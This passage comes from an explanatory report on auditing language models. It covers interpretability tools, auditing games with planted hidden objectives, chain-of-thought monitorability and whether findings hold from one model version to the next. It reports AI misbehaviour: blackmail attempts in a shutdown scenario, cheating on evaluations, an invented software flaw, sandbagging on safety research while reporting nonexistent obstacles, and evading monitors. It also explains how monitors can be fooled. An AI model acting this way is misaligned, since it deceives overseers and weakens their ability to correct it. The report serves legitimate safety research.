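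The penalty also removes faint signals. Suppose λ is 0.2, all directions have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and a passage contains the bridge at strength 1 and another concept at strength 0.1. Leaving out the bridge would add 1² = 1 to the error, while including it adds only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the penalty, so the autoencoder includes it. Leaving out the other concept adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, while including it would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, so the autoencoder drops it. If the auditor is looking for the faint concept, she won't find it in the description.

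Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature in the largest responded most strongly to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it after the bridge and tested the name in two ways. First, Claude 3 Opus graded about a thousand of the feature's activations by how well the text matched the name. The text matched very well where the activation was strong, but weaker activations also occurred on text about similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Second, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while Sonnet answered a question, and Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

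Interventions like this let an auditor test a suspected cause directly. The same researchers found a feature that was active on many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When they raised the feature to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they forced it strongly negative on code with a real error, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. Someone who could only send the model questions could not have run this experiment.

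However, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warns that naming features after the passages that activate them most gives a false sense of security, since the "bridge" feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues consider weak activations less important because the strongest ones affect behaviour most. Both points seem right. An auditor who used such a feature as an alarm would have to set a threshold, and setting it low enough to catch faint cases would cause many false alarms.

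She would also need to know whether the feature activates *every* time the bridge comes up, which the researchers found harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature responded strongly each time. An auditor needs this kind of reliability to conclude from an inactive "deception" feature that a model isn't deceiving anyone. The presence of such a feature proves little, since a model needs some representation of lying even to summarise a spy novel.

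### How much of a model the features cover

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active features per token on average, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance at that one layer was therefore unexplained. Many of the features were also "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

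| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

So an autoencoder 32 times as large yielded about 11 times as many working features. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. Some of these features might also have stood for things so rare that they didn't come up in ten million tokens.

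The live features can also miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically need larger autoencoders to get their own features. Common ideas such as deception get features fairly easily, but an unusual phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour might not. Tests from outside the model are also weakest on rare events, so an auditor who combines the two methods may find that they miss the same things.

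### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder can list the concepts active at a layer, but it doesn't show how the model combines them to produce an answer. Researchers study this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output. For example, a graph could show which features led a model to complete "The city at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge is" with "San Francisco".

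The auditor first needs features for several layers, so that she can describe the whole run as a set of active features. For each pair of connected features, she calculates how much a small increase in the earlier one would change the later one, and multiplies this by how active the earlier one was. Suppose the bridge feature has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to a later feature for San Francisco, for a contribution of 2. If the San Francisco feature has a total strength of 3, the bridge accounts for two thirds of it, and features for "city" or "southern" might supply the rest. She continues up to the output and deletes the weakest links until the diagram is small enough to read. Then she suppresses the bridge feature and checks that "San Francisco" becomes less likely. She needs this check because the calculation treats effects as proportional, and in a neural network they often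 aren't.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Hugging Face's website, the researchers traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry, and circuits that handle more than one language.

A graph can show the auditor a cause of an answer, which neither a probe nor a list of features does. But it covers only one output in one context. Creel's warning about following one input through a system applies, because the next input may take a different path. The graph also can't show a cause if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

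### Reading words the model has not said

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool called the Jacobian lens, which needs less computation. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. The researchers measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts to remove effects specific to one context. This produces a table of multipliers for each layer, which can be applied to new activations to get a ranked list of words.

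The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also had the model concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the lens's list although the sentence had nothing to do with fruit.

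Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether they matter, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically held 6% or 7% of the concept's variance. Yet swapping it for the readable part of another concept put that concept's word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Variance is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's behaviour a tool explains. The third that an autoencoder leaves out could be unimportant or could contain what the auditor needs.

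The lens can also help detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention, which is hard to detect with tests from outside. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed the directions for words that signal a test, and ran six variants of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none.

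The model evidently behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but this was not the main reason, since it still refused in most runs and often said that blackmail was wrong. An auditor who read only the original answers would have recorded no blackmail. The 7% figure is not an estimate of what the model would do in real use, because nobody uses the model with those directions removed.

Anthropic has applied the lens to material from its audits of commercial models. One case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model. An auditing program fed the model invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team, and the model ignored them without saying why. The words "fake" and "injection" ranked high in the lens at that point, which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. In the pre-release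 audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a flaw in some software and decided to make one up. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it began to add the invented flaw, before it had written any word suggesting deception.

These few cases show that the lens can detect hidden reasoning, but not how often it would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The model can also perform well-practised tasks without using these word directions much, and the researchers accept that a harmful habit might become automatic in the same way. If so, a fault that training had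 thoroughly reinforced could be among the hardest to see.

### Whether the tools help auditors find hidden faults

To test whether inside access improves an audit, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a fault and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. It also cites a 2025 game by Taylor and co-authors in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to measure how often auditors would succeed, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

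Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built many more models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

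| Tool given to the agent besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Strengthening a direction associated with honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

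The three best tools needed only the model's inputs and outputs. Strengthening "honesty" made the agent perform worse, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Taken together, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

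Autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone. When given an autoencoder, the agent noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight attempts. With two of the tools that use a helper model, it succeeded 15 times each.

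In another case, none of the white-box tools helped. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Making it write the user's side of the conversation revealed the secret, because it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Transluce measured a milder sensitivity to users' identity in commercial models.

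Auditors need more than the access an ordinary customer has. They must be able to send the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation, and to write the start of the model's answer. A company can grant both without revealing the model's weights, but a typical chat product offers neither. The results give mixed support to Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. Access to internals helped with some models, but more freedom over the inputs helped more.

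The agent was also a weak auditor in some respects. When one model secretly wrote programs that passed only the tests it had been shown, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and never worked out what was wrong. A skilled person might have done better with the same evidence. On the hardest models, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

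Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, while a fault from ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave versions of two openly released models, Mistral and Qwen, hidden aims such as promoting a fictional dessert. They used an existing set of features to explain as much of each model's activations as they could, then trained a small autoencoder on what was left. The autoencoder found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the hidden aim appeared as in comparison answers. Suppressing these features strongly enough eliminated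 the behaviour. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on conversations in which the aim was already visible. An auditor who has such conversations has already found the fault and needs the tool only to explain or remove it.

### What scale changes

Scale can make this work harder in three ways. First, larger models have more parameters and probably need more features to describe them. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples it. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law of the computation used. Under such a law, each further reduction by the same percentage requires multiplying the computation by the same factor, so progress is predictable but each step takes more computation than the last.

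Someone also has to find out what the features mean. A person who spent one minute on each of the 34 million features would need about 280 years of full-time work to cover just the middle layer of one version of the model. The researchers called exploring features at this scale an open problem.

More computation per answer can also make a model harder to audit, even if the model stays the same size. Models now write long stretches of reasoning and carry out tasks that take hours. If an agent produces a million tokens and up to 300 features are active on each, an auditor has up to 300 million activations to consider at one layer. She can have a program search for features she already suspects, but she can't read an attribution graph for every step.

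Longer answers may also let an auditor read some of the model's reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word directions in Sonnet 4.5, its score on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They think writing the steps down reduced the model's need to hold them internally. An auditor could then use the text in place of some of the internal evidence, provided the text accurately records the reasoning.

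A model may also use concepts that people don't share, which would bring back the mismatch that Burrell described. The Jacobian lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary, and some of its word lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful that they fail to recognise. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that has no name, but the auditor would still have to describe it. She could strengthen the feature and watch what changes, though she might not recognise the effect either.

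There is little evidence of how common such concepts are. Many of the known features are abstract but easy to understand, such as the one for errors in code. Others take a specialist to understand. For example, the lens identified a protein's biological function when the model had read only its raw sequence, and most auditors would need a biologist to see the significance of that. The experts whom the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how far models will come to rely on concepts that humans lack.

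### Whether scale also helps

More capable models can do much of this work themselves. Claude 3 Opus graded the bridge feature's activations, and if a model also writes the labels, the main obstacle becomes the cost of running it rather than the 280 years of labelling. Templeton and colleagues found that newer models already rated such examples more accurately. Larger models may also be easier to read in some respects. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models.

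*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes automation further by training a language model to answer plain questions about another model's activations. An auditor could ask about a secret instruction, for example, and get a one-sentence answer. The oracles did better than all the other interpretability tools compared on tests where a model was keeping a secret. In *AuditBench*, an oracle helped the agent find the hidden opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts, compared with eight for the autoencoder. The agent was fairly small, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of the same tools.

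Automation is a good reply to the claim that human effort must grow with the size of the model. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the tools recover only part of what is in the model. An automatic label may describe a feature's strongest activations and miss the rest, just as the name "Golden Gate Bridge" does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that tools which describe activations in sentences can make up content that the activations don't contain. Researchers can check the answer when they planted the secret themselves, but nobody knows the secret in a real audit, so auditors need to test a fluent explanation by intervening on the model. The usefulness of automation then depends on how far auditors can trust the AI systems doing the work.

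People who agree that models are opaque can still disagree about how soon this might change. In his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). The tools have improved since then, and the work on the Jacobian lens shows that a method that needs little compute can reveal a reason for good behaviour that the answers alone did not. But in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues still judged white-box methods too immature to make up for the likely decline of other kinds of oversight. For now, auditors can use these methods to support a suspicion or explain a fault they have found, but not to conclude that a large model has no other faults.

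## Written reasoning as evidence, and its decline in newer models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and an auditor can read it without examining weights or activations. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues rated it the most informative signal for monitoring a model. One AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But this works only as long as models need to write out their reasoning or tend to do so anyway, and both are becoming less true of newer versions.

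### Why long reasoning had to pass through text

Developers found that models solve harder problems when they write out the steps. They did not design these chains of thought for oversight. Writing the steps helps because of how the transformer works. This design, used in nearly all leading language models, runs each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current and earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, the model can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something. A longer question lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't raise that limit.

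A model can get around this limit by writing a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack and serves as the starting point for another 100 steps. Suppose a puzzle applies 500 operations to a number, each depending on the result of the one before, with no shortcut. The model needs at least five passes through the stack, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. The paper, which has contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, adds that people can understand this text by default because models learned to write from human language. This readability is not guaranteed, since a model could in principle give its words private meanings.

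Training also helps keep reasoning models' written reasoning candid, because developers mostly reward the final answer and don't grade the reasoning before it. A model that loses reward for telling a user it will cheat has no such direct reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before they misbehaved.

They distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing from tasks where it only tends to write. A monitor can rely on the text much more when the task requires it. AISI's tests of cheating show how unreliable the tendency is. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, often without discussing it in their reasoning. Models can vary how much they write before each action,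 and some wrote almost nothing before the action that AISI flagged. A shortcut such as looking up the answer online takes little planning, so a model doesn't need to write about it.

### Readable, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is *readable* if a person can follow it, and *faithful* if it gives the considerations that actually produced the answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

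Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, was readable but a poor guide to its behaviour. After the model tried to attack a real software project during AISI's tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An overseer who trusted the written reasoning would have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake.

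Written reasoning can also be far from complete and still be enough for a monitor. If a model leaves out nearly all of its calculation but writes "Let's hack", the monitor can still detect the intent to hack. And if a model recorded every real step in a private code, its text would be faithful but useless to anyone who couldn't read the code.

Researchers need different tests for these properties. Korbak and colleagues suggest having another model grade the reasoning for clarity, or changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning to reach it. Neither test shows how much misconduct an overseer would catch. *Monitoring Monitorability* measures that more directly, by asking a monitor questions about a model's conduct when the researchers already know the answers. In some tests, researchers add a hint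 to a problem and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the model. In others, the monitor must determine which steps the model took, or whether the model's work has a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

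### How the view could close

Korbak and colleagues presented chains of thought as a fragile opportunity for oversight. Training that rewards only right answers does not reward legible reasoning, so more of it could make the text drift away from readable English. If developers also grade the reasoning, to make it shorter or less offensive, the model could learn to write acceptable text that no longer reflects how it decides. Even training only the answers to look good may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers could also adopt a new architecture that lets a model reason at length in its activations without writing anything.

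Publishing a model's reasoning could let users report problems, but it would also put pressure on the company to make the reasoning look safe, so Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about it. Keeping the reasoning private makes auditors' work harder. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, it could read the model's reasoning, but it had never had that access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

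The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. If monitorability declines during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). But some loss might be justified if grading the reasoning improves a model's behaviour enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expresses the same reservation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026).

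### Control over the text, from March to September 2026

A model that can control its written reasoning could use that ability to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published a test of this ability called CoT-Control. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model may have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) lists three groups of instructions: suppressing information, adding information and changing the style. A model succeeds if its reasoning follows the instruction. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't avoid one word on request would probably struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

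The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models followed fewer than 10% of instructions about their written reasoning, with a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models followed 37.8% to 69.3% of such instructions when they applied to the final answer. One model told to avoid "XOR" noticed that it had already used the word, wrote "Oops", and used it four more times. Training with rewards for correct answers reduced control more than tenfold, so it seemed that more of this training might keep the written reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI called the results encouraging.

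The researchers acknowledged that they had not tried training a model to control its reasoning and could not explain why control was so low. A low score also does not guarantee that a monitor will catch much, since text can mislead even when the model is not deliberately controlling it.

OpenAI then began reporting the measure for its new models. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, gives scores for three successive models at similar reasoning lengths.

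| Model | Length of reasoning | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Length matters because a model has more chances to slip in a longer text. Ten thousand characters of English come to roughly 2,500 tokens, so the scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are not directly comparable with the later ones. The other three scores are directly comparable with each other. Astra tends to write shorter chains, which alone would have raised its overall score but can't explain a gap between chains of similar length. The September figures cover only the question-answering part of the test, where the increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

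OpenAI's examples show that success can mean different things. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Astra did so throughout, but it wrote out all its working, so a monitor could have followed it. In another, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The text revealed nothing about how it got the answer. However, the task only required recalling a single fact, which a model can do without writing anything.

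Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards right answers, whereas the same kind of training had reduced control in the models studied in March. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the increase. It had not found the cause by September, but it did find that control rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing anything.

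### What experts expected in May, and what AISI found by December

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Some concern the chain of thought, while others concern activations, actions or messages between AI systems. For instance, systems now keep their memories as text, which an investigator can read, but might later store them as lists of numbers. Weights might also keep changing between sessions, so an auditor would no longer have a fixed version to examine.

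AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about several of these risks. They disagreed about whether architectures that reason in activations will replace those that reason in text, and whether developers can prevent harm just by watching a model's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If developers can do this, losing the written reasoning would matter less. The experts also disagreed about how much it proves when a model behaves well in a staged scenario designed to tempt it, and whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning would remain so in real use.

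At that point AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for current systems. By December its tone had changed. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on pre-release tests of new models and conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of these tests measures how hard a problem a model can solve without written working. Researchers give the model mathematics problems, have it answer without showing any steps, and express the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the December report on a Chinese news site, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it, a nearly sevenfold increase. This fits with OpenAI's system card, which cites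 AISI's suggestion that the measure may have risen by about an order of magnitude.

The 40 minutes are how long the problem takes a student, which doesn't show how much calculation the model does. A student may spend most of that time looking for the right idea, which a model might recall or find by trying many ideas in parallel. The limit on consecutive steps still applies, but Astra apparently gets more done within it. That makes the experts' dispute about new architectures somewhat less important, because a model with the current architecture can already do much more without writing out its reasoning.

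It also means that a task must be harder before a model has to write out its reasoning. If an act of sabotage would take a skilled person 20 minutes to plan, a monitor could once have expected to find much of the plan in the reasoning text. With Astra it might not, at least if planning sabotage is like solving mathematics problems, which is uncertain.

### What monitors still catch

Monitors still detect a good deal, partly because most of Astra's decline in monitorability comes from writing less. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests like those in *Monitoring Monitorability*, without asking either model to hide anything. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, but the gap narrowed for longer chains. Astra often wrote short chains that left out the evidence, and its chains were empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

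Comparing chains of equal length explains the decline but may understate its practical effect, because overseers have to work with whatever the model writes at the setting a customer has chosen. At the medium setting, Astra's chains were substantially shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

The length of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the decline. In a test using health queries, OpenAI changed the question in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, even in longer chains. On coding tasks that models could complete only by breaking a constraint, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate, but vague wording causes much the same problem for a monitor either way.

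Monitors that also see a model's actions are harder to deceive. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that when OpenAI instructed models to evade monitoring, Astra escaped monitors that read only its reasoning more often than Sol did, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did better still in some tests. Yet in OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that could read the full record of reasoning and actions. But a monitor sensitive enough to catch nearly everything may also raise many false alarms. OpenAI's production system, which must pick out what is urgent enough to page a person, did less well.

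Models still have difficulty controlling what they write in long reasoning. According to the Chinese account of the December report, recent models are better at leaving out specified content on request, but struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra can hide the steps for solving a hard problem inside text about something else. These findings are reassuring for tasks that need a lot of written reasoning, although failing to find such an ability doesn't rule it out.

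All these tests of control also rely on explicit instructions, and following an order to leave out a word is different from deciding to conceal something. The December report reportedly gives no figures on how often models choose to conceal things in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately little.

In another case, nobody told the model to hide anything. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety. They then gave it closely matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as improving AI capabilities. In most of the sessions where the researchers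 first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misconduct.

The researchers have no evidence that this was strategic. Marcus Williams, quoted in the same post, thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Either way, a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have missed the behavior.

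Less revealing text also makes the evidence that newer models behave better harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought. If Astra writes less that could incriminate it, some of the difference may reflect what it writes rather than what it does. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in a test based on actions. Researchers planted a forbidden shortcut among very hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

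OpenAI regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. But it expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misconduct if monitorability keeps falling at this rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The company is looking into monitors that read activations and into training models to confess. It is also investigating whether it can reverse the decline in monitorability in later versions.

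## Whether findings about one version hold for the next

The argument's third premise is that evidence about one version of a model does not automatically hold for the next. For example, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was a poorer guide to its conduct than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a conclusion about monitoring that held for Sol held less well for Astra. An auditor can still apply some evidence to a new version if she has reason to think that whatever the evidence depends on has stayed the same.

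### When two models count as the same

Identical weights are the strictest criterion and the easiest to check. The auditor computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if even one weight does. But this criterion also rules out harmless changes. For example, engineers often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits in memory, which alters nearly every weight but may leave most answers unchanged.

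Two models have a common ancestry if developers trained both from the same earlier weights. For example, Qwen2.5-14B is an openly released base model, meaning one that hasn't been through post-training. Its developer turned it into a chat model, and another company, DeepSeek, turned it into a reasoning model. Ancestry is a weak guide to conduct, since a company can make both an honest and a dishonest model from the same base, but it is a better guide to whether an auditor's tools will still work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites an experiment on models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction in the activations that revealed the trigger in one model also worked on others with different hidden goals, as long as they came from the same base.

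Average scores can hide large differences in behaviour between versions of a model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked pairs of related models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3. More than half the questions were so easy or so hard that they could show little change. Of the rest, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%, and it did worse in physics. The higher overall score would have misled an auditor who had approved Llama 3 as a physics tutor.

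She also needs to know how often the same version gives different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeating a question to the same version changed the answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A difference of that size between two versions may be noise.

The last criterion is a similar internal mechanism. Two models can refuse the same requests through different internal computations, and Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and co-authors which found that the mechanism depends on the post-training method. Auditors would most like to apply this criterion, because a shared mechanism would be a reason to expect similar behaviour on untested inputs. However, current tools recover too little of a model's internal computation to establish similarity across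 the whole model.

None of these criteria suits every claim. Just as Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time, sameness is best defined relative to a finding. Two versions count as the same for a given finding if they don't differ in anything the finding depends on.

### One more day of training

Suppose an auditor has just finished examining a model, and the company then trains it for one more day on conversations from its customer-service desk. Which of the auditor's findings still hold?

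She can keep the finding that the first training run used no medical records, because later training can't change what happened then. She can't simply keep her test results. The old version passed 10,000 independent tests, which put its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, but those tests sampled the old version's behaviour. She might argue that the two versions behave alike. If they differ in whether they pass on a fraction q of inputs, then

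new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q

To show that q is below 3 in 10,000, she would have to run 10,000 inputs on both versions and find no difference in their outputs. That would show that the new version fails on fewer than 6 in 10,000 inputs. Running the same inputs on the new version alone, without a failure, would show that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000. Comparing outputs therefore saves her no tests. She could run fewer tests only if she knew something about how the training changed the model.

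A finding that a model has an ability is more likely to hold for the next version than a finding that it lacks one. If she had got the old version to write working malware, she could presume that the new version still has the ability, even if her prompt no longer brings it out, because studies that Tsatsos cites suggest that further training mostly reuses the computations already in a model. If she had failed, she could presume much less, because further training can weaken a refusal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work in which harmless training alone increased harmful responses by about 6.5%.

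She may also have a probe that detects dangerous requests and a finding that the model has no hidden aim. She can probably keep using the probe if she recalibrates it, but she can't rely on the finding unless she can show that the day's training didn't introduce a hidden aim.

Other changes can disturb more of the evidence than a day of training. They fall roughly into this order:

| Change | What usually stays | What the auditor has to check again |
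|---|---|---|
| New instructions | All weights | Behaviour under the new instructions, alarm thresholds |
| Light post-training | Ancestry and most internal directions | Behaviour, including on unrelated subjects, and thresholds |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | Ancestry, perhaps many features | All of the above, and whether written reasoning is still informative |
| New first training run | Perhaps the architecture | Everything the model learned, with newly trained tools |
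| New architecture | Some concepts and the test questions | Everything, including whether the tools apply at all |

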